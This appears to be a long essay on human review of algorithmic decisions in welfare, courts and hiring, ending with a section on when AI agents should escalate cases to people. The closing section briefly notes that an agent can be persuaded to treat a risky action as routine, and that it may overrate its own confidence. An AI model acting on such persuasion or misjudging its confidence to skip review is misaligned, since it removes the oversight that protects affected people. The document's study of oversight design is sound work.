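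The best evidence that staff can correct a machine comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

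For a time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the data behind the scores, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared calls in which staff had seen the same score but the correct scores differed. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

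An agreement rate could not have shown this. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge a case on information other than the score. The study shows that wrong scores influenced them less than correct ones, but not that they caught most of the errors.

Other research on the same hotline found that workers disagreed with the tool in about a third of cases. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points if staff had always followed the scores, compared with an actual difference of 9 points. The smaller gap shows that the workers' judgement changed the results, but it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

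*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of child-welfare workers discussing cases. The workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Some agreement with a machine may therefore be coincidence, because a worker who ignores a mid-range score will still often reach the decision it points to.

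### Do overrides improve the outcome?

The largest recent test of whether reviewers can improve on a machine that works as designed, which is different from noticing a faulty score, comes from Sweden's public employment service. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. An algorithm predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommended either independent job search or a support programme. A caseworker then met the jobseeker remotely and made the decision.

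Jobseekers chose a meeting time but not a caseworker, and the agency assigned caseworkers more or less at random, so on average the caseworkers saw similar people. Rambjer looked at how many of the jobseekers left to search alone found a job. If the programmes go to the people most at risk of long unemployment, the others should do well without them. Their employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure.

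The algorithm's accuracy left caseworkers room to improve on it. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It also relied heavily on data about the jobseeker's postcode area, while the caseworkers had talked to the jobseeker.

Caseworkers may have been pursuing another goal, such as giving places to the people who would benefit most. They had to record a reason when they departed from a recommendation of job search assistance, the most common kind of coaching. When the reason was that the person would soon find work anyway, their judgement was better than chance, so poor prediction cannot fully explain why they departed from the algorithm. But caseworkers who departed from it more often also had fewer jobseekers in work afterwards, so it is hard to see how they could have been achieving any employment goal. Caseworkers also gave more places to people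 born in Sweden, whom the algorithm had recommended too rarely given their job prospects. Employment fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants.

Rambjer's method comes from research on American judges. Before a trial, they decide whether to release or detain the defendant, in many places using a risk score. It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by comparing judges who heard similar cases but released different shares of defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones.

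The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking details of a case. These results support Green's low opinion of judges' overrides in general, but they also show that human review can improve decisions when the right judges do it. A court would have to track the results of each judge's overrides to identify them.

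Judges can also gradually stop following a tool. Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the law increased releases only slightly. The falling agreement rate there did not mean that judges had become better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

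### What separates these settings

| Setting | How often staff departed from the machine | Time per case | What disagreeing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | About 5% | Not known | Evidence of a higher risk |
| Job centres, Poland | Under 4%, plus altered answers | One interview | A justification |
| IPIC, UK Home Office | Not known | Not known | A written explanation |
| PXDX, Cigna | Not known | 1.2 seconds | Not known |
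| nH Predict, UnitedHealth | Not known | Not known | Risking discipline (alleged) |
| Hotline, Allegheny County | About a third | Not known | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores |
| Employment service, Sweden | Not known overall | One remote meeting | A recorded reason or a committee's approval, for some changes |

Having to justify an override does not by itself explain the differences. Allegheny's workers faced some of the stricter requirements in the table and still overrode wrong scores. Requiring reasons only for overrides probably discourages some that are warranted, but removing that requirement would not help a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case.

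A reviewer's own knowledge of the case seems to matter more. The hotline workers could judge the case from the call and the records, whereas Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the file. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, also finds that oversight depends on policy, the organisation, professional role and the technology, not only on the reviewer's tendency to trust a machine. Polish caseworkers met the person, but they worked with a secret formula that was used to meet a quota.

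Knowing the case is not enough, though, since Swedish caseworkers and most judges knew their cases and still made worse decisions than the algorithm. The type of error may explain this. Allegheny's scores were wrong because the underlying data were wrong, and a worker looking at the same family's records could see that something did not fit. The Swedish algorithm's errors were mostly due to weak prediction, and nothing in the file would reveal them to a caseworker. Swedish caseworkers could also correct a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, so some factual errors may have been fixed before an override was needed.

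This explanation is tentative because the studies measured different things. The Allegheny study tested whether staff responded to errors, and the Swedish study tested whether overrides did more good than harm. Hotline workers might notice many faulty scores and still overrule more sound ones. If the explanation is right, agencies should ask reviewers to check the facts behind a recommendation and let them correct any errors, but be more wary of letting them replace a prediction with their own.

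## Experiments on why reviewers defer and what reduces it

Agencies' records rarely show why a reviewer agreed with a machine. In an experiment, researchers can knowingly give people wrong advice, or randomly choose who sees a score, and compare the results. Such experiments suggest that people follow bad advice for several reasons. One is special trust in machines, but this is often weaker than the idea of automation bias implies.

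### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the pupil's favourite subject and the family's social position, along with a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Participants earned more for accurate answers. The prediction automatically became the answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

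Letting reviewers change the predictions made the answers slightly worse. They were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when nobody could change the prediction. The reviewers changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they were less likely to change the worst ones. They changed 60% of the predictions that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest, and their changes to the worst predictions were also smaller.

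The participants left the worst advice unchanged, but they had little chance of recognising it. They had only the facts the model had used and never found out how the pupils had scored. If a pupil's result was far from the prediction, the profile itself was probably misleading. Swedish caseworkers had a similar problem with errors that nothing in the file revealed. The experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers who have a payslip or a medical letter that the software never saw.

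Participants who could change the predictions were also more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41), even though those answers were less accurate by 0.6 percentiles. That fits Green's worry about false assurance, although the loss of accuracy is small.

### Do people trust machines more than other people?

Someone who follows a machine's bad advice might have followed the same advice from a colleague, so researchers have to present similar advice from both to isolate automation bias. Sele and Chugunova's participants were as likely to change a model's prediction as a person's. When they made changes, they moved the person's prediction about 0.9 percentiles further than the model's, a small difference given that the average change was more than ten percentiles.

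Researchers in the Netherlands looked for the same effect in a public-sector task. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

The second of these experiments did find a different bias. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Either kind of advice can therefore give reviewers a respectable reason for a decision they already favoured out of prejudice. The last experiment, with civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal,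 which the researchers thought had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe its 2023 experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant made 12 decisions, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to pay back.

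About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow it as the second group was to follow the fair AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people overrode the fair AI in favour of such preferences.

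The professionals who followed the generic AI may have had reasons to do so beyond blind deference. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic models were about 91% to 92% accurate in the researchers' checks, compared with 85% for the fair ones. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, so a reviewer in that position can notice that a machine discriminates and still follow it.

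### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use volunteers with no experience of the task and no stake in it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. The count is rough, because their list of nine repeats one study and their breakdown adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found the bias recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and two gave experts an unfamiliar task. The bias was much weaker in the three studies that gave experts familiar tasks. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

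Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias comes from participants who have no reason to make an effort. An online worker who is paid the same for a careless answer as for a careful one will sensibly accept the machine's answer. But experts have more knowledge as well as more motivation. A count of studies cannot separate the two, and it omits the size of the effects. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about hiring and lending, yet they still followed discriminatory advice.

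*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of experts, conducted at a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see. This let them test whether a higher score helped an applicant without knowingly showing officers a less accurate score.

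Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, typically by about two points, seeing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the officers' decisions were largely independent of which score they saw is a little too strong. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about one percentage point, and because only about 4% of these applicants got in, that would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

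Still, the officers clearly did more than follow the score. They read recommendation letters that the models did not use, and no score automatically advanced or rejected anyone. The experiment does not show that they would have caught a model's error, because neither model was known to be wrong and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

Other trials that Lee and colleagues review also found that professionals used their own information. At Georgia State University, roughly two thirds of the times advisers stepped in to help a student plausibly depended on information the algorithm did not have. In another trial, giving judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

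Professionals can also reject a machine's advice when they should follow it. In early experiments, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. A reviewer who reacts this way will look independent but make more errors.

Advice from language models may be harder to resist because it comes with fluent explanations. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other half.

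This is a large effect among experts doing their own kind of work, so expertise alone is not enough protection. But the other doctors had good advice on every case, so some of the gap may come from that help rather than from harm done by the errors. A third group with no advice would have separated the two. Ziadeh and Knoche found that research on conversational systems had mostly dealt with suggestions for analysing data, which is quite different from deciding whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit.

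### How a score can improve human decisions

Two field trials in child protection found that a score helped staff. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) worked with an agency where teams of about six people had only minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. For a randomly chosen part of the 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, and were free to ignore it.

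Children whose cases came with a score went on to have 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of six percentage points. The teams chose better which cases to investigate at every level of predicted risk. They did not investigate more families overall or simply investigate more children with high scores. The score also roughly halved the differences in harm between groups defined by race, ethnicity, gender and income.

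The teams' notes suggest this happened because workers who saw a score paid more attention to every child named in the report, which adult had custody, and what was new in the latest call. The score already summarised the family's history, so they may have spent less effort searching for it. The workers had also helped design the tool and knew what information it left out, which probably made it easier to concentrate on that information.

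The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, so it shows that the score improved workers' decisions. It does not show whether workers with the score decided better than the algorithm would have alone. To examine that, Grimon and Mills estimated the best results the agency could have had by letting the algorithm decide. The workers with the score did about as well or better, but the estimate is imprecise.

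*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. The trial found that the score led supervisors to arrange services or foster care for more of the children at highest predicted risk, and that later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because moving a child to another home may change who is in a position to report. Still, agreeing with the score was apparently useful in Northampton, and a remedy that discouraged it there might have done harm.

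### Lower agreement and better decisions

Measures that reduce deference can make reviewers disagree with a machine more often without improving their decisions. In the invented example below, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Invented example | Wrong recommendations overridden, of 100 | Sound recommendations overridden, of 900 | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
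| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 93% | 90 |
| Reviewers told to be more sceptical | 60 | 80 | 86% | 120 |
| Reviewers given a document the machine lacked | 60 | 20 | 92% | 60 |

Telling reviewers to be sceptical changes the agreement rate more than giving them the extra document does, but it increases wrong decisions by a third. The extra document reduces wrong decisions by a third and hardly changes the agreement rate, so an agency that monitored only that rate would choose the wrong remedy.

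Some of the better evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants in several criminal cases and saw the view of a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own. Wrong advice affected their judgement, particularly when it came first, and made it less accurate. Ziadeh and Knoche cite further studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately after forming their own view.

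Reviewers who reach their own conclusion before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. But they must then work through every case from the beginning, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. They may also stick to a first judgment that is worse than the machine's prediction, and most of the Swedish caseworkers would probably have done better to change theirs.

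Hiding the score altogether prevents reviewers from deferring to it, but can also lead to harm. In the child protection trial, more children ended up in hospital with injuries when the teams handling their cases had no score than when they had one. Hiding a score makes more sense if it is known to be poor, but then the agency should ask why it uses the score at all.

Some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed found that a general explanation of how a model works helped people understand it and avoid trusting it too much. In others, the explanation only added to their workload. The benefits came in tasks where people had to judge a prediction based on many variables. Explanations were less useful when the evidence was a text or an image, because people could look at it themselves.

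The interface in the Joint Research Centre's experiment listed each applicant's characteristics with plus and minus signs, so professionals with the generic AI could see that it counted being male in an applicant's favour. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Everyone who had AI advice saw such an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have discriminated even more without one. It does show that transparency is not enough if reviewers have no instruction or incentive to act on what it reveals. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

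Planted errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss and also give reviewers practice at finding them. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues tested a form of this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail occasionally in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small, and the trainees knew far less about their task than a benefits officer does. An agency that planted errors would have to use invented cases, or catch the errors before they took effect, so that nobody lost a benefit because of the test.

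Regular feedback might have a similar effect. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants none, because in many real uses nobody learns quickly whether a prediction was right. But an agency can confirm a wrong address or a misread payslip within days. If an appeal corrects such an error, the agency could tell the official who approved it.

Accountability can reduce deference, depending on what reviewers have to answer for. Linda Skitka and colleagues had students operate a flight simulator with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors associated with automation bias. Students who were accountable for other aspects of the task did not show the same improvement. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, its employees had to answer for departing from the predictions, and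 more accountability of that kind would have increased deference.

Reviewers also need enough time, but there is little evidence on how much. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI as the number of variables grows, and that overloaded users either accept its advice to save effort or stop using it. People who search long texts or many images get tired and may look only at what the AI has highlighted. These findings don't establish a safe caseload, but agencies could find one by randomly varying the number of cases per reviewer and checking a sample of the decisions.

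The child protection teams made better decisions in the same few minutes once they had a score, so time is not the only thing that matters. Most of the improvement was in the more complicated reports. Software that assembles the file may therefore leave a reviewer more time for judgement, provided the employer does not increase the caseload.

A reviewer from outside the organisation has less reason to protect its interests, which is an advantage given what the professionals in Germany and Italy said about their priorities. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of this independence. The success of British disability claimants at tribunals doesn't isolate it either, because the tribunal also hears them in person and often sees new evidence. To measure it, an agency would have to randomly assign similar appeals to inside and outside reviewers and give both the same evidence.

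### From sign-off to appeals

In all these experiments, people received advice before making a decision. None appears to have tested whether a reviewer who hears an appeal defers less to an automated decision than someone who signs it off, so any conclusion about appeals is an inference.

Human review seems most promising when an appellant supplies a new fact. Sele and Chugunova's participants could not identify bad predictions because they knew nothing that the model did not. An appellant who produces a marriage certificate or a bank statement gives the reviewer information that the model lacked. The admissions officers and child protection workers also had information from outside the model, and they did not simply follow its scores.

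An appeal also gives the reviewer a reason to suspect an error. If people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than those who were rightly refused, the reviewer sees wrong decisions more often than a colleague who signs off every refusal. Reviewers who see errors regularly should find it easier to stay alert, like the trainees who had seen their automated aid fail.

Other differences may make reviewers defer more. The decision has already taken effect, and reversing it may mean telling a colleague or an employer that they were wrong. If the appellant disputes a prediction and has no new document, the reviewer is in much the same position as the participants in Zurich, except that the reviewer also has the complaint.

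Hearing the appellant can also introduce bias. A reviewer may learn the appellant's accent, appearance or ethnic background, which may not have been in the file. The Dutch finding on stereotypes suggests that some reviewers would then be more willing to accept a machine's negative assessment of some appellants than of others. A confident speaker with a weak case may also do better than a nervous one with a strong case.

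Reviewers can't easily decide an appeal before learning the machine's answer, because the appeal is against that answer. The agency could still withhold the machine's score and reasons until the reviewer has read the new evidence and written down a provisional view. This would add only a little work to each appeal, and there are far fewer appeals than first decisions.

Researchers could run a direct test using old cases whose correct outcome is now known, half of them wrongly decided. They would assign each case at random to one of three kinds of review. In the first, the reviewer would see only the file and the automated decision. In the second, the reviewer would also read the person's written statement, and in the third, the reviewer would speak to the person. The researchers would count how many wrong decisions each kind of review corrected and how many sound ones it reversed. The cases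 would already be closed, so a reviewer's mistake would not cost any claimant money.

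## When an AI agent should hand a case to a human

Reviewers cannot look at every case, so an organisation that uses an AI agent needs a rule for which cases the agent should pass to staff. An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as issuing a refund or starting to recover a debt, as well as answering questions. The simplest rule compares the cost of a review with the harm a mistake would do. It gives an exact answer, but the accuracy of that answer depends on how well the organisation knows its agent, its reviewers and the harm mistakes cause.

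### The cost threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule from two costs. Handing over a case costs c_l, the reviewer's labour. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Acting is cheaper when this is less than c_l, which means:

**p > 1 − c_l ÷ c_w**

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. If a review costs €8 and a wrong action does €200 of harm, the threshold is 1 − 8 ÷ 200, or 96%. An agent with a 90% chance of being right should hand the case over, because acting would cost €20 on average. At 98%, acting would cost only €4 on average, so a review would waste money.

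### Fallible reviewers, shared costs and overconfidence

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small AI model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and the same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, handing over a case costs €8 plus 10% of €200, or €28 on average, so the threshold falls to 86%. An organisation could easily abuse this result, because the worse its reviewers are, the fewer cases it has to send them. It may do better to improve its reviewers.

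The formula also assumes that whoever sets the threshold counts all the harm. If the firm bears only €20 of the €200, and reviewers are again always right, its own threshold is 1 − 8 ÷ 20, or 60%. An agent with an 80% chance of being right would then act, because acting costs the firm €4 on average and a review costs €8. The customer bears another €36 on average. From the customer's side, the firm should also hand over the cases between 60% and 96%. If the firm bore less than €8 of the harm, it would save money by never handing over. Compensation and fines can narrow this gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

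The agent may also misjudge its own chances. If it overrates them by ten points, a threshold of 96% works like one of 86%. When its real chance is 88%, it estimates 98% and acts, which costs €24 on average, while handing the case over would cost €8. The firm cannot fully correct this by raising the threshold, because the agent reports 100% whenever its real chance is 90% or more. An agent that underrates itself by ten points never reports more than 90%, so with a 96% threshold it hands over every case.

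Shaikh proves that, at the cost threshold, the average loss from errors in an agent's confidence is at most the average size of those errors times the cost of a wrong action. An average error of ten points could therefore cost up to €20 a case here. The worst cases are those in which the agent is wrong but appears confident. In Shaikh's simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the cases the small model would get wrong looked like ones it would get right. The model also handed over 37% of cases instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

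An agent's confidence must also distinguish easy cases from hard ones, not just match its accuracy on average. Suppose an agent is right in 99% of easy cases and 81% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and reports 90% confidence every time. That matches its overall accuracy, but the agent hands over every case, at €8 each. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would act on the easy cases and hand over the hard ones, at an average cost of €5 per case.

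### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The cost threshold is much older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues state this rule with the cost of a wrong answer set at 1 and the cost of declining at λ. The system should answer if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − λ. If declining costs €8 and a wrong answer costs €200, λ is 0.04 and the threshold is again 96%.

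For yes-or-no questions, Chow's rule has the system decline when the probability of yes falls in a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. This is easier than estimating every probability exactly, because the system does not have to distinguish 88% from 96% when the answer is yes either way.

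This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a benefit does €400 of harm, wrongly paying one does €100, and a human review still costs €8, the agent should be 98% sure before it refuses a claim but only 92% sure before it approves one. Separate thresholds may also help when the agent's probabilities are unreliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best balance between errors and undecided cases, and proposes a different threshold for each class.

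*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. A case may be ambiguous, because the recorded facts fit more than one answer, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. More training data will not resolve an ambiguity caused by a missing fact. A separate filter can screen for unfamiliar cases by checking how closely each one resembles the training data before the model answers, so the organisation does not have to rely on the model's own confidence.

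Chow's rule uses only the machine's confidence. Learning to defer, which *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced, also takes into account how likely the human receiving the case is to be right. The system should hand over a case when the expected cost of human error, plus the cost of asking, is lower than the expected cost of its own error. If asking costs €8 and an error costs €200, the human's chance of being right must exceed the system's by more than four percentage points. The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

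| Invented case | Agent right | Human right | Average cost of acting | Average cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records conflict and nobody can check them | 70% | 70% | €60 | €68 |
| A call to an employer would settle the question | 90% | 99% | €20 | €10 |
| Long but routine calculation | 99% | 97% | €2 | €14 |

Under Chow's rule, the agent would hand over the first two cases. Under learning to defer, it would hand over only the second, although it is much less sure about the first. In the first case, the agency should also ask whether it has to act, since it could drop a debt that nobody can establish. In *Predict Responsibly*'s experiments, the best learning-to-defer systems did better than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

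Few organisations know how often their reviewers are right, let alone in which cases. Most caseworkers at Sweden's employment service did not improve on its algorithm, though the service might have expected them to. Organisations also can't learn whether help would have improved a result unless the agent asks for it, as *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper calls the failure to ask when help would have made a real difference a "missed-support error". It proposes that the agent ask for help in a small random share of the cases it would otherwise have kept. A benefits agency that did the same would get a continuous audit of its agent's unreviewed decisions.

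### When several agents need the same person

A review may cost more than €8 if it delays other cases. If each handover causes €12 of delay elsewhere, its full cost is €20 and the threshold falls from 96% to 90%. But the delay depends partly on how many people the firm employs, so a firm that cuts staff can use the resulting delays to justify fewer handovers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that the restaurant booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. A customer's chance of reaching a person may then depend on how many staff are working.

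In their own model, several agents share one person, and each agent lacks a fact it needs. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that does not depend on the fact, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each delay, search, interruption and answer carries a penalty.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask a person sooner. In one example, a missing fact is in the records half the time, where a single search would find it, and the person who could supply it is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so it needs the person in 50% of cases. An agent with other work should ask at once and keep working while the person answers. If the person is away, it searches and withdraws the question if it finds the fact. This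 agent uses the person in 75% of cases, but its total costs are lower than if it had searched first. Asking few questions therefore doesn't reliably show that an agent is well designed, just as a high containment rate doesn't reliably show that a chatbot is good.

The agents also cannot rank their questions by urgency alone. In another example, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its missing fact probably is not there. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third task. Scoring each task separately cannot produce this change, so something has to coordinate the queue.

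Wang, Liu and Wang built a method that does this. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. Accounting for the shared queue contributed little to this saving in small sets, but in larger simulations its contribution grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that agents never act on a guess, which is optimistic for a benefits office.

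Reviewers may also become less accurate as they get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people whose performance eventually falls as they handle more cases. If reviewers' accuracy dropped from 90% to 80% late in a shift, the threshold in the example would drop from 86% to 76%. The fatigue curves are assumed, not measured, but the simulation shows how unnecessary handovers could tire reviewers and harm people whose cases need careful review.

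### Handing over before an irreversible step

Waiting can help, because an agent that keeps working may find evidence that settles the case. Shaikh's simulation compared two rules. One handed over as soon as that looked cheaper than finishing the job alone, while the other allowed for what the model might learn by continuing. The first handed over 68% of cases and the system gave the right answer in 93.4%. The second handed over 40%, was right in 96.0%, and cost less. (The accuracy figures are flattering, because the stronger model's success rate did not fall when cases were harder.)

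That result holds only while waiting does little harm, which stops being true once the agent does something it cannot undo. Lin and colleagues argue that a handover is most valuable before such a step and may become less valuable as consequences accumulate. An agent that checks only the risk of failure would treat two equally risky cases alike, even when a simple question would rescue one and the other is beyond help. Late handovers at Alibaba had the worst results, although customers' moods made that comparison difficult.

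An agent should be free to keep reading and searching, but should hand over a doubtful case before it takes a step that may be hard to reverse, such as sending a demand, closing an account or taking money. Whether a step is reversible depends partly on the person it affects. An agency can repay a wrongly taken €100 next month, but that will not undo a missed rent payment.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent should hand a case to a human if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so an agent that is 99% sure still needs approval to do something irreversible. The guide lists sending emails as an example of an irreversible action. Taken literally, the rule would require a person to approve every routine acknowledgement, and reviewers who approve hundreds of those a day are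 unlikely to notice one that needs attention.

### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

The best reason to hand over a case may be that the person affected asks for a human. The request partly offsets the firm's incentive to keep cases, because it comes from the person who bears most of the harm. It is also evidence that the decision may be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 30 are wrong. If 60% of the people with a wrong decision ask for a human, and 10% of the others do, there are 18 requests from the first group and 97 from the second. The agent is right in only 84% of these 115 cases, well below the 96% threshold, so refusing the requests on the basis of its original 97% confidence would ignore this evidence. Reviewing all 115 costs €920 and could prevent up to €3,600 of harm.

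The UK's Article 22C and Spain's customer service law, where they apply, entitle people to a human regardless of the software's level of confidence. The organisation should build such duties into the agent's fixed rules, because an agent that weighs a legal duty against the cost of staff time will sometimes break the law.

An agent should also hand over a case when it lacks the authority to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the organisation should decide in advance which actions need approval and attach that requirement to the tool that carries them out. A model can misjudge which actions are sensitive, and someone can persuade it to treat a risky action as routine. If separate software checks each action before it runs, persuading the model is not enough to bypass the restriction. The request for approval should name the exact action and its consequences,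 since "Are you sure?" gives the human nothing to assess. *Think Before You Act* (2026) also proposes that the agent hand over the case when it is unclear whether a rule permits the action.

A mistake can do more harm to someone who is distressed or vulnerable, even if the agent is just as likely to be right. If a wrong action that does €200 of harm to most people would do €2,000 of harm to someone close to losing their home, the confidence the agent needs to act alone rises from 96% to 99.6%. Few agents could justify that much confidence, so a fixed rule is more sensible than a calculation. The agent will also miss people who stay calm or do not mention their circumstances. The organisation should let people say they need help without having to sound upset, and it should have someone available to give it, because a 40-minute queue does little for a frightened person.

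Finally, a human may know a fact that the agent needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish a missing detail from something the agent cannot verify. If a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent should ask for those details. If it cannot confirm that an earlier payment went through, it should make one limited check, then hand the case to a human if it is still unsure. The agent's general confidence is irrelevant in both situations because it lacks information the action requires. The claimant or an employer often has that information, and asking them may avoid a handover.

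### What the agent should pass on

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to tell the reviewer what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what the human has to decide. *Think Before You Act* adds the action the agent intended to take, the rule that stopped it and the agent's reasoning. Shaikh's system also passes on the results of the agent's searches and the evidence it found. For a dispute, the reviewer needs the person's own words and documents, any deadline, and a list of steps that have already taken effect, such as sending a letter or making a deduction.

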